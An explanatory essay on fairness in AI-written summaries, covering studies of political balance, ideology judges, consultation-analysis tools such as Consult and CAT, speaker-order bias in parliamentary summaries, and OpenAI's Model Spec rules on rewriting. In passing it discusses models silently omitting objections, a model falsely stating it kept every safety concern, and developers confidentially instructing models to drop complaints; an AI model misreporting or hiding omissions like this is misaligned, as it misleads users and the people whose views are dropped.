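A service that summarizes several articles about one event also has to divide the space between them. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, studied this in April with 13 open-weight models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and 181 news events. Every event had coverage from left, centre and right outlets. They measured five things:

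- *Neutral tone:* the share of sentences that are neither positive nor negative
- *Equal shares:* the gap between the most and least represented political leanings
- *Proportional shares:* how closely the summary's mix of leanings matches that of the articles
- *Names:* how many of the people, places and organizations in the articles appear in the summary
- *Attitude to names:* whether the summary treats the most frequently mentioned ones as positively or negatively as the articles do

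These aims conflict. If three articles about an event lean left, one is centrist and one leans right, equal shares would give each leaning a third of the summary, while proportional shares would give the left 60%. (Summaries of public consultations raise a similar problem with many more voices.) If all five articles criticize a senator, a summary that keeps their critical tone will score worse on neutrality.

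No model family did well on all five measures, and the largest model in a family was often not the fairest. Llama 8B and Gemma 12B each beat the other sizes in their families on four of the five measures, though Gemma 12B was the worst in its family on proportional shares. The advantage of medium size is less clear for Qwen, whose 72B model was best on neutral tone and equal shares. A developer who wants the fairest Qwen model first has to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

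Instructions to be fair changed the tone and the shares, sometimes for the better, but they barely affected the attitude to names and caused summaries in all three families to omit more names. Leaving a person out of a summary avoids describing them unfairly, but it also means readers don't learn about them.

Huang and colleagues also gave the models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles. By their measure, only 4% to 22% of the summaries' content was centrist, compared with 33% for an even split, which is the opposite of centre-collapse. The models and the task were different, and so was the scorer, a small classifier trained to predict the politics of news articles. If that classifier seldom labels anything as centrist, almost any summary will look polarized. In Kennedy and colleagues' study, by contrast, Gemini 3 Pro and the other commercial models tended to label too many articles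 as centrist.

### Relying on one model to score ideology

Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only relative to the single judge they used. Research on similar judges suggests that another one might have given noticeably different results. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), pairs of LLM judges agreed on whether a response was for, against or neutral in only 61% to 72% of cases. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of 0.626 between the average score of three LLM judges and the average of three people's ratings for 100 responses. The judges captured the general direction but often differed from people on particular responses.

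Labels can also depend on the outlet's name. Park and Kim gave six models the same articles under different outlet names, and the models' ratings shifted towards each outlet's reputation. Articles without a strong slant were the most affected. Invented outlet names also had an effect if they sounded political. Kennedy and colleagues gave their judge only the text of each summary, which limits this problem unless a summary mentions its outlet.

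Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges that agreed closely, but all of them placed a deliberately balanced response to the left of centre. The balanced response scored 15.5 on average, compared with 50.1 for a left-leaning response and −62.3 for a right-leaning one. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) chose its judges partly for their differing political leanings, which should make shared mistakes less likely.

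Scoring both the article and the summary, as Xia and colleagues did, also helps. If a judge rates everything slightly too far left, the error largely cancels out when the two scores are compared. A judge that calls nearly everything centrist is a worse problem, because it will miss many real changes. Readers from different political sides could check a sample of the pairs, especially those where the judges disagree.

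### Is the centre neutral?

Better scoring could show how often summaries move towards the centre, but not whether they should. The case for centrist summaries can run as follows:

1. A summarizer that serves people of all political views should not favour one side.
2. On a political issue, the sides stand to the left and right, and the centre is equally far from both.
3. A summary written from the centre therefore favours neither side.
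4. So a summarizer should write from the centre, whatever the article's own position.

There are good reasons to accept the first premise. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) accept that neutrality respects people's freedom to decide for themselves and that reasonable people disagree. Partisan news can also make people more hostile to the other party, so a calmer summary might help.

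The second premise is weaker. Fisher and colleagues argue that moderate views are a political position like any other. In the invented city, a councillor who wants to ban camping only at night holds a view that both the ban's supporters and its opponents may reject. The centre also depends on who takes part in the debate. If a new councillor proposed jailing anyone who camps, the midpoint would move even though the camp hadn't changed.

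The third premise fails when leaving something out helps one side. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position favours whoever is already stronger. The summary saying that the square is open again omits the arrests and the shortage of beds, so the council would like it best, even though it is the calmest of the three and contains no partisan language.

Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and compare eight ways of approximating it, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer avoids bias but is unhelpful. Presenting every reasonable view takes space and requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. Labelling a biased answer alerts the user to the bias but doesn't remove it.

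In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality without needing a midpoint. They call a response neutral if it gets the highest approval that two opposing sides can give equally. Suppose 40% of each side approves of one response and 70% of each side approves of another. Both are balanced, but only the second could be neutral in this sense, because the first leaves both sides less satisfied than they could be. Under this definition, saying nothing is not an easy way to be neutral.

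In one experiment, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. When an answer gave each side a short paragraph, the two sides' approval differed by less than 5 percentage points on average. A text can therefore win approval from both sides without taking a moderate position. However, the experiment tested answers, not summaries. Approval is a riskier standard for summaries because readers who haven't seen the article might approve of one that misrepresents it.

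Suppose a newspaper columnist writes that the camping ban is cruel and the council should resign. A centrist summary might read, "The column discusses the debate over the city's camping ban." That is accurate but misleading, because it presents an attack as a discussion. A better summary would read, "The columnist calls the ban cruel and says the council should resign." This keeps the column's slant, as a faithful summary must, but attributes the opinion to its author. The summarizer favours neither side, so the summary satisfies the first premise without being centrist, and the fourth step doesn't follow.

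*News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) extends this reasoning to ordinary news. It argues that journalists deliberately choose or quote morally charged words, and it presents a method for keeping those words in summaries. Attribution is harder in ordinary news because a report's slant may show only in what comes first. Readers who want to know what happened at city hall may prefer a summary without the slant, but readers deciding whether to trust the newspaper need to see it.

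*A dispute where the evidence favours one side.* Now suppose the mayor says that crime in the square halved after the police cleared the camp, a critic says it didn't change, and the article cites police figures that show no change. A summarizer aiming for the centre might write, "The mayor and critics disagree about whether crime fell." They do disagree, but the summary leaves out the police figures, which support the critic. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one. *MODS* (2025), which describes a system for writing balanced summaries of debates, makes an exception for questions such as whether the earth is flat.

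A defender of the centre could reply that the argument applies only to values. Stray and colleagues draw this line, asking people whether they favour carbon taxes but not whether climate change is happening. The limit is sensible, but news articles often mix the two kinds of dispute. An article on the camping ban may cover both whether it is cruel, which is a question of values, and whether it reduced crime, which is a question of fact. A summarizer has to separate these questions before it can determine where balance is appropriate, and the mayor may not accept that the police figures settle whether crime fell.

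## Summaries of public consultations and parliamentary debates

In a public consultation, a government invites comments on a plan before deciding on it. The British government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025). Decision-makers can't read every response, so they depend on a summary, whose writer has to divide a few pages among thousands of people.

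### Three rules for five sentences

Suppose a council plans to turn a street beside a school into a cycle route, and 1,000 people send in comments. Of these, 920 support the plan and 60 oppose it, mostly because they would lose parking. The other 20 report one safety defect: a new bus shelter would hide children on the school crossing from drivers. An official wants a summary in five sentences. Three rules for dividing the space all sound reasonable:

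- *By numbers:* each group gets the same share of the summary as it has of the submissions.
- *Equally:* every position gets the same space.
- *By consequence:* the point with the most serious consequences gets the most space.

| Rule | Sentences on support | Sentences on opposition | Sentences on the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| By numbers | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Equally | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| By consequence (one version) | 1 | 1 | 3 |

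A summary that divides its space according to how many people hold each view would probably give all five sentences to the supporters, because it can only allocate whole sentences. Even in a 100-word version, the defect would get two words.

No summary can follow all three rules, because the defect would have to take up 2%, exactly a third, and more than a third of the space at once. A longer summary wouldn't help, since each rule sets a share of the space. Choosing a rule is therefore a value choice, and it is hidden if the summary doesn't mention it.

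Two of the rules also require further judgments. Equal space requires someone to list the positions. If the official splits the opponents into those worried about parking and those worried about trees, there are four positions instead of three, and the opponents' share rises from a third to a half. Space by consequence requires someone to rank the consequences, and a shopkeeper who expects to lose customers may disagree with the ranking.

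Going by numbers depends on an honest count, even though it seems to avoid such judgments. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a newspaper report on a 2023 British consultation about vaping. The health department identified 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and nearly all the responses from bots opposed restricting disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. If officials had counted every response, support would have been about a fifth.

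A compromise is to state the numbers in one sentence ("Of 1,000 submissions, 920 supported the plan, 60 opposed it and 20 reported a safety defect") and use the other four for the arguments. This is probably the best summary of the cycle-route comments, because figures show proportions in few words. The official still has to decide how to divide the other four sentences among the arguments.

### Whether people feel represented

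For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, including tipping, tariffs and refugee policy. Five LLMs wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people, who had not contributed to the opinions being summarized, each wrote their own view on one question, read a summary, and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected that view.

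The researchers then trained a small model to predict such ratings. Its predictions correlated with the human ratings at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM they tried as a judge. They used the small model to score 18 LLMs on inputs of 10 to 300 opinions. The scores, which also covered informativeness, neutrality and suitability for policymakers, ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale of 0 to 1. Scores rose with input size up to about 100 opinions and then levelled off.

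To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on whether current US tariffs would do good or harm, and another 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways.

Under the first definition, people belonged to a minority if they thought most Americans held a different opinion. Every model's summaries represented these people less well than other participants, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. On the raters' five-point scale, those gaps are about two-thirds and one-sixth of a point.

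Under the second definition, the researchers used software to pick out the tenth of opinions that least resembled others with the same stance or topic. Most models also represented these opinions less well, with an average gap of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was at most 0.002.

The people who felt they were in a minority and the people who held unusual opinions overlapped by less than 10%. One person who felt outnumbered had written that more data was needed on tariffs, an opinion many others shared. Someone else held the unusual opinion that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but didn't feel part of a minority.

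These results have two weaknesses. The minority scores came from the trained judge, which may be less reliable on unusual opinions, and neither definition identifies the smaller side of a dispute. On tariffs, the software looked for unusual opinions among supporters and opponents separately, so it found people with rare arguments on either side. It might well pick out the 20 people who noticed the bus shelter, but not the 60 opponents as a group.

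Whether the gap is unfair also depends on the rule for dividing space. If a summary gives each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, a rare opinion gets less and can be expected to score lower. The lower score is a fault if every position deserves equal space, or if the rare opinion is about a dangerous crossing.

Including a minority's arguments in a summary may not give those arguments much influence. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes an experiment in which 5,734 people in Britain discussed divisive issues using the Habermas Machine, an LLM from Google DeepMind that writes statements a group might agree on. Participants preferred its statements, which included the minority's criticisms, to those written by human mediators. But support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones.

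### Speakers in the middle of a debate

Readers of a parliamentary summary need to know who said what, because they may want to hold a particular politician to account. Standard scores for summaries are poor at checking this. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) illustrates the problem with a toy debate in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. A common measure of similarity in meaning gave a higher score to a summary that left Ringo out (0.71) than to a fair paraphrase that included all three speakers (0.62).

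Their alternative scores each speaker separately:

1. An LLM summarizes the debate.
2. A different LLM reads only the summary and writes down the issues, positions, arguments and proposals it attributes to one speaker.
3. Software compares this reconstruction with the speaker's original speech.

A speaker left out of the summary gets a score near zero. On the toy debate, this method scored the fair paraphrase higher (0.56) than the summary that omitted Ringo (0.51). Three experts checked 30 of the reconstructions and judged 96% of them accurate.

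The researchers applied the method to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches in total. Five LLMs summarized each debate in several ways. In the simplest, the model received the whole debate at once. In the one-layer method, it first summarized each speech under fixed headings such as "position" and "proposal", and then combined the results. In the two-layer method, before combining the results, the model also summarized all the positions together, all the proposals together, and so on.

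The table shows the scores that the study's published regression coefficients imply for speakers at different points in a debate.

| Model | Method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Whole debate | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One layer | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Two layers | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5 | Whole debate | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
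| GPT-5 | One layer | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | Two layers | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | Whole debate | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | One layer | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Phi-4 | Two layers | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 received the whole debate, it represented the first speaker far better than anyone in the middle. Phi-4, a much smaller model from Microsoft, favoured speakers at the end and often left out those in the middle entirely. GPT-5 came closest to treating speakers alike.

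In a parliament, party spokespeople usually speak before ordinary members, so early speakers may say more that belongs in a summary. But that difference can't explain why one model favoured the start of the same debates and another favoured the end.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that layered summarizing reduces the problem. The figures support this for two layers, though the differences between speakers shrank partly because the summaries represented the first speaker less well. A single layer was less reliable and made Phi-4's bias toward the last speaker much stronger. Telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on the order bias, and GPT-5 represented speakers less well when given this instruction.

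Two other gaps remained. Speakers of languages with less text online scored lower, even when the models worked from official English translations, though the scoring software may also be weaker in those languages. The Claude models kept more of what left-of-centre parties said. Phi-4 did too, but this was measurable only after layering made it ignore fewer speakers.

By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found no consistent effect of order when they tested two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions. Their measure may explain the difference. A summary can represent the third and 400th comments at once if they make the same point, but a politician's score depends on the summary naming her.

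### Asking the model to count first

Frequency-framed prompting is meant to make summaries reflect how common each view is in the source texts. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) borrow the idea from psychologists, who found that people reason better about "how many out of 100" than about probabilities. The prompt tells the model to work out how many of the texts express each view, and then to write "a balanced summary that accurately reflects the frequency of these opinions".

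They tested it on 900 sets of eight product reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split between two opinions, and the rest were split 75 to 25 one way or the other. One measure compares the mix of opinions in the summary with the mix in the source, and a lower score means a fairer summary. The table shows some of the results when they also prompted the model to think step by step.

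| Model and texts | Without counting | With counting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reviews | 30.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-3.5, reviews | 34.8 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, tweets | 38.4 | 33.0 |
| GPT-3.5, tweets | 36.2 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, reviews | 25.5 | 30.0 |

The gains were modest and uneven. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, often got worse, and in one example it wrote the summary without counting first. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may count more reliably. The fairest summaries came from prompts that included the true counts, which suggests that someone who wants a summary that reflects the numbers should do the counting separately.

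More accurate counting doesn't help to choose between the rules. If a summary includes only the most common points, even a perfect count of the cycle-route comments would leave the defect out. The prompt also has to name the categories in advance. If these are "positive" and "negative", a report of a dangerous crossing fits neither, so somebody has to anticipate such reports and add a category for them.

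### Consult, a British government tool

The Incubator for AI, a government team, built Consult to sort consultation responses for civil servants. The software generates a list of themes for each question from all the responses, and policy officials add, edit or remove themes. In a separate step, an LLM marks which themes each response mentions, and a dashboard shows officials how often each theme appears. The officials write the final report themselves.

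In 2025, the Incubator for AI tested Consult on a consultation about reforming disability benefits. For 87,738 responses, 125 people looked at the themes Consult had assigned and corrected them. The team measured agreement by averaging the F1 scores of individual responses:

F1 = 2 / (1/recall + 1/precision)

Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found, and precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If the reviewer marks themes A and C and Consult marks only A, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67.

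Consult scored an average of 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged in 73% of responses. The tool did equally well on responses from people with and without disabilities. *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (Makinson and colleagues, 2025) gives a score of 0.76 for an earlier test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures.

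The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult agrees with reviewers more than reviewers agree with each other, but the set-up made that result likely. Every reviewer started from Consult's answer, so each reviewer's version differs from it only by that person's corrections, while two reviewers' versions differ from each other by both sets of corrections. Reviewers also spent a median of 19 seconds on each response, so they may have left some doubtful themes uncorrected.

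The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) offers a fairer comparison, for a similar tool. CAT scored 0.93 against labels researchers made by correcting its work, but 0.75 against labels people made without seeing it. The two tests used different questions, so anchoring on the tool's answers may not explain the whole drop. Where the department could compare people with each other, CAT generally agreed with them at least as well as they agreed among themselves. This is good evidence that such tools can sort responses about as well as people.

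### What happens to a rare theme

Neither evaluation shows that the tools would reliably pick up something like the bus shelter. When the Incubator for AI checked whether corrections changed the ranking of themes, it left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses because it considered rare themes less important to the overall interpretation. The shelter, at 2%, would have been left out. Reviewers also marked 4.5% of responses as making a point that was missing from the list of themes. The evaluation presents this as reassuring because it means no common theme was missing. But 4.5% is about 3,200 responses, which could easily include a rare but serious theme.

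CAT deals with this more directly by looking for both main themes and "golden insights", which only a few people may have mentioned but which are highly relevant to the policy. This combines two of the rules, since CAT reports main themes with counts and includes golden insights because of their consequences. Officials kept most of the golden insights that CAT suggested in live consultations. However, the blind test covered only main themes, of which CAT found 75%, so it is unclear how many serious rare points CAT misses when nobody corrects it.

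Officials can also remove themes they consider "unimportant from a policy perspective". The department that proposed the plan therefore decides which criticisms of it count as important, although someone has to make this choice and people who know the subject are well placed to. CAT's users had to write a comment justifying each theme in the final list. Publishing those comments, along with the removed themes, would let outsiders see how they chose.

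The Department for Transport cautions that the counts don't measure public opinion, because people choose whether to respond, and that a common theme doesn't necessarily deserve more influence. In its guidance, the department prefers phrases like "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. This avoids false precision, but readers of the cycle-route report couldn't tell whether 55% or 92% of respondents held the dominant view.

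### The case for using these tools

Without AI, analysts often read responses hurriedly or only in part. The Department for Transport notes that people sometimes analyse only a sample of the responses to a large consultation, whereas CAT processes every one. Even when analysts read every response, the department's guidance recommends drawing up the list of themes from 100 to 200 of them.

A sample can easily miss a rare point. An official who read 100 of the 1,000 cycle-route comments at random would have about a 12% chance of missing all 20 reports of the defect. If only one person had reported it, the chance would be 90%. Software that processes every comment at least has a chance of finding it.

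Consult also saves a lot of time and money. Horton (2025) reports that it grouped more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in around two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Officials could use the time saved to read the unusual responses themselves.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI could let more people take part in democratic discussion by summarizing thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person. Agencies struggle to learn much from huge volumes of repetitive comments, while citizens' assemblies, which discuss issues in depth, typically have only 50 to 200 members. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that LLM summaries often underrepresent minority views, and they want AI to support people's judgment without replacing it.

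However, using AI may discourage some people from taking part. Sharoff cites a study of 1,850 Germans that found people were less willing to join discussions that AI would help to run, especially if they were already sceptical of AI.

### Checking how a submission was used

*Consult* (May 2025), a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, identifies the tool's model as GPT-4o, describes each step, and explains that civil servants review the results. The tool's code is also public. The Department for Transport mentions AI in its privacy notices. It had drafted a similar record for CAT but had not published it when the evaluation came out.

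These documents describe the tools in general, as most duties to disclose AI use would require, but not what happened to an individual respondent's comment. According to DSIT, there is no appeals process because Consult makes no decisions, and each department handles questions about responses in its own way. The record also includes unresolved legal concerns about whether using AI satisfies the need for every response to be "appropriately read and considered".

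Consult doesn't decide policy, but if it files a comment about the school crossing under "parking", an official who relies on the dashboard may never learn of the danger. The person who wrote the comment would spot that mistake at once. Both tools already store the themes for each response, so before finishing its report, a department could give people a reference number to look up how it had classified their comments.

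Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, a product that records small-group discussions and identifies themes while participants are still in the room. They can then challenge and refine the software's interpretation.

This would be harder for a national consultation. Thousands of corrections could use up the time the software saved. An organized campaign, or whoever sent the 90,000 fake responses about vaping, could dispute every classification. Departments could limit these problems by accepting corrections only for a short period and only about what a comment said, not about the policy. The extra work seems worthwhile because one misfiled comment might be the only warning of a real danger. A department could try accepting corrections on a small consultation first.

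People who looked up how their comment was classified wouldn't learn how much weight it received. The 20 people who wrote about the bus shelter might all find their comments correctly filed under "road safety", even if the five-sentence summary the council received mentioned only support for the plan. To discover this, they would also need to see the summary, the full list of themes, and the rule the summary's writer used to choose among them.

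## What AI developers tell their models about summarizing and rewriting

When an LLM writes a summary, some of the rules it is meant to follow come from the company that trained it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. The Model Spec includes fairly detailed guidance on editing other people's words.

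The rules described below come from the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI revises the document often, and its *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026. These dealt mainly with teenage users, false premises in questions and a model's limits. The notes mention no change to the rules on rewriting text, but both revisions also included small edits that the notes don't describe.

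### Changing only what the user asked to change

The Spec has a rule for tasks that "transform" a text, such as translating, annotating or reformatting it. OpenAI tells models not to change "any aspects of the text" beyond what the user or developer requested. In a chat, the model may point out that something else needs changing. When another program will use the output directly, the model "should just follow transformation instructions without comment".

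OpenAI illustrates this with a request to add type labels to a short function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function starts its search at 0, so it returns 0 for any list of positive numbers. The model should add the labels without fixing the bug. In a chat, it should also warn the user about the bug and mention the one value it had to alter.

This rule, applied to speech, is stricter than some transcription companies' style guides. If a user asks a model to divide a transcript into paragraphs, the model should leave "he be late" unchanged, because the user asked only for paragraphs. "Clean this up" is harder to interpret because it could mean deleting "um" or rewriting the grammar. The bug warning is a poor guide for handling dialect, because a note that the grammar may need correcting would treat the speaker's dialect as a mistake.

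The rule is hard to apply to summaries, because a user who asks for one wants nearly everything in the text to change but hasn't said whose points to drop. The rule doesn't mention summaries, but it refers to a safety rule that does. The safety rule allows a model to translate, paraphrase, summarize or correct material the user supplies, even if the model would normally refuse to write such material, as long as it adds nothing new of that kind. OpenAI reasons that the user already has the text, so transforming it does little extra harm. A model therefore has less reason to drop an abusive remark from the minutes of a meeting, but the safety rule doesn't help it choose which other remarks to keep.

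### Loaded words and missing viewpoints

On controversial topics, OpenAI wants models to "avoid subjective terms unless quoting directly or citing specific sources". Under this rule, a summary could report that a columnist called a camping ban cruel. The rule includes no test for whether a term is subjective, so a summary saying that campers "defied" a police order might comply.

OpenAI says that when a topic has several sides, models should "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Those two standards can conflict. In the invented cycle-route consultation, few people gave the warning about the bus shelter, so it had little acceptance in that sense, but a visit to the street could provide strong evidence for it. OpenAI's wording doesn't settle which standard should take priority. Most of its examples are answers to questions, such as whether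 to raise taxes on the wealthy, where there is no source text to represent faithfully.

Two other rules cover omissions. Models must not steer users through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", but that rule applies to a model pursuing its own agenda. Models also shouldn't mislead users or third parties by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth". Including third parties is useful because many people who read a summary didn't request it.

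However, both rules describe purposeful conduct, and a model can make a silent choice without intending to. It might drop an objection only because the summaries it learned from tended to drop objections. On a strict reading, that breaks neither rule. A broader passage applies more clearly, because it tells models to be forthright about their actions, especially "anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". A manager could reasonably be surprised to learn that a summary had left out the only safety complaint.

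OpenAI's most definite disclosure rule applies when local law requires a model to omit something that the Spec would otherwise allow. Every affected response must then tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI requires this notice only for omissions required by law, but an ordinary summary could carry the same kind of notice, such as "This summary leaves out individual objections to save space."

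The Spec also has a fairness rule, which OpenAI illustrates with two students, Mike and Maria, who submit the same mathematical proof and should get the same score from the model. This is a small counterfactual swap, like Rickman's test on care records, and Gemma's summaries would probably have failed a version of it. But the rule is about helping users make decisions, so it applies less clearly to a summary that someone else will later use to make a decision. It also mentions demographic details and protected traits but not dialect, which can reveal a speaker's race or region.

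### Summaries that go straight into other software

Each rule in the Spec has one of five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Users and developers can't override root or system rules. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can change them, so that any shift stays visible. The advice to state assumptions and ask questions is only a guideline, so a user's tone or the context can override it.

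The advice on asking questions doesn't apply when a program will use the output. In that case, OpenAI wants the model to produce exactly what the developer requested, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. Many AI scribes and similar tools use LLMs this way, so the guidance discourages models from raising questions in many of the settings where a record can affect someone's care or liberty.

OpenAI has a practical reason for this, because an extra sentence can break a program built to accept only data. But developers can give the model a separate place for comments. One of OpenAI's examples has a function for clarifying questions, and a developer could similarly add a field for what a summary left out.

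Developers can also tell a model to take one side, and OpenAI accepts that the user may not know this. OpenAI holds ChatGPT itself to a stricter standard. Under OpenAI's rules, a model must not quietly follow a developer's instruction in a way that misleads the user, unless the developer has marked the instruction as confidential. That exception could cover many instructions, since vendors such as Axon keep theirs secret. A developer could confidentially tell a model to leave complaints out of meeting summaries, and the user might never find out.

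### From a written rule to a model's behaviour

Developers have to train a model to follow the rules they publish, and they can use the written document at two stages of training. First, they can prepare sample requests with answers that fit the document and train the model to produce similar answers. Then they can have the model write several answers to one request, rank them by how well they fit the document, and adjust the network to make the higher-ranked answers more probable. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution at both stages.

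After training, instructions from the developer and the user shape each answer. A hospital's AI scribe might run on a model trained to be objective. The scribe's vendor might tell it to keep notes under 300 words, and a doctor might ask it to focus on medication. If the note omits a patient's worry about side effects, the cause could be the training, the word limit or the doctor's request.

Anthropic says it wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) primarily for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people, so that they can tell whether an odd behaviour is intended. Azar describes the constitution as a move from rigid rules to reasoning from principles. Such reasoning may handle unfamiliar cases better, but outsiders can more easily test whether a model follows a specific rule, such as leaving a bug in place.

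Neither company claims that its models fully behave as described. Anthropic promises to be open about the gaps, for example in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. OpenAI gives four reasons for such gaps:

- Training can lag behind changes to the Spec.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.
- No training covers every situation.
- A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently elsewhere.

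The last reason matters most for dialect. A model trained on examples like the faulty code might learn to leave code alone but still change "he be" to "he is", because standard English is more likely to follow most of the text it was trained on. Adding an instruction to the prompt may not help either, as Cunningham and colleagues found when they told models to give parliamentary speakers equal attention.

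### Testing whether models follow the rules

In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports broad improvement over successive models, though a small part of it comes from judging older models by newer rules. A few examples can show that a model breaks a rule, but passing them is weaker evidence that it follows the rule, particularly for something as specific as how it handles one speaker's dialect in a long transcript.

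Tests of political even-handedness that consist of questions have a different limitation. A model can describe both sides of the abortion debate fairly when asked about it and still drop one side's best argument when summarizing a report. To detect that, the test has to compare the summary with its source text. A test that rewards balance could even count the pull towards centrist summaries as a success.

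A better test for summaries would use pairs of invented meetings that differ in only one respect. In one version, a junior employee raises an objection in African American English, and in the other, she raises the same objection in standard English. Another pair could have a junior employee raise the objection in one version and a director raise it in the other. Researchers would then count how often the summaries include the objection, how often they change its meaning, and how often the model tells the user about any change.

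### One heated meeting, four responses

Suppose a warehouse is planning a night shift. Eight people argue about it for an hour, and most of them support it. Jordan, the newest employee, says, "I ain't doing no nights. That back gate don't be locked." In AAE, the second sentence means that the gate is usually unlocked. The manager, who missed the meeting, pastes the transcript into a chat and asks for a summary. The model could respond in four ways:

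- *Summarize silently.* "The team backed a night shift from March. Jordan refused to take part and said the back gate isn't locked."
- *Ask first.* "Who will read this, and should I include individual objections?"
- *State the selection rule.* "The team backed a night shift from March. Jordan objected to working nights and said the back gate is usually unlocked. I kept decisions and safety concerns, left out an argument about pay, and put everyone's remarks into standard English."
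- *Offer two versions.* One lists the decisions in three lines. The other gives each person's position and quotes the main objections in the speaker's own words.

The silent summary contains an error and a silent choice. "Isn't locked" states a habit as a present fact, so a manager who finds the gate locked that afternoon may conclude Jordan was wrong. The summary's "refused to take part" and the alternative "objected to working nights" are both defensible, but the first makes her sound uncooperative. The manager can't detect either problem without reading the transcript.

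Asking the manager first what the summary is for would help, if the manager knows. OpenAI recommends that a model ask a question when a guess would be useless, such as when a user wants a Valentine's card for a husband the model knows nothing about. If somebody asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, answer, and mention the assumption. If a photograph of a pill bottle is blurry, the model should ask for the name of the medicine instead of guessing. Asking would also be a sensible way to handle an inaudible word in a transcript.

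Stating the assumption is more important for a meeting summary than for the question about colleges in Rochester. In both cases, the model can easily write a usable draft and correct it later. But the person asking about Rochester knows which city they meant and will notice a wrong guess, while the manager doesn't know what was said at the meeting, so he can't notice that something is missing.

Asking also gives the decision to the manager, who may be responsible for the gate. Jordan has more at stake and isn't in the chat. Asking whether to keep her grammar could also draw unwanted attention to how she talks, so it would be better to ask about everyone's speech.

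A statement of the rule takes the manager a few seconds to read and helps only if it is specific. "This summary covers the key points" would be useless to him. The statement can also be wrong, since the model generates it in the same way as the rest of the text and may write that it kept every safety concern when it missed one. If the manager copies only the first two sentences into an email, his colleagues won't see the statement.

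With two versions, the manager can easily see the choice by comparing them. This works well when the summary has two audiences, such as directors who want the decisions and a safety officer who wants the objections. Otherwise, he has to read more than he asked for, and he may forward the short version anyway.

### What interruptions cost

OpenAI tells models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. As an invented example, suppose the manager requests 500 summaries a year, and five of them would silently drop an objection that matters. Answering a 15-second question about each summary would take him 125 minutes a year, or 25 minutes for each objection saved. Reading a one-line statement for three seconds instead would take 25 minutes a year, or five minutes for each objection. Learning about an open gate is easily worth five minutes, and might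 be worth 25.

The calculation assumes that every question or statement works, but people stop reading messages they see 500 times a year. The calculation also adds the manager's lost minutes to the risk Jordan faces working near the open gate, even though these fall on different people. A model that considered only its user's convenience would ask and disclose too little.

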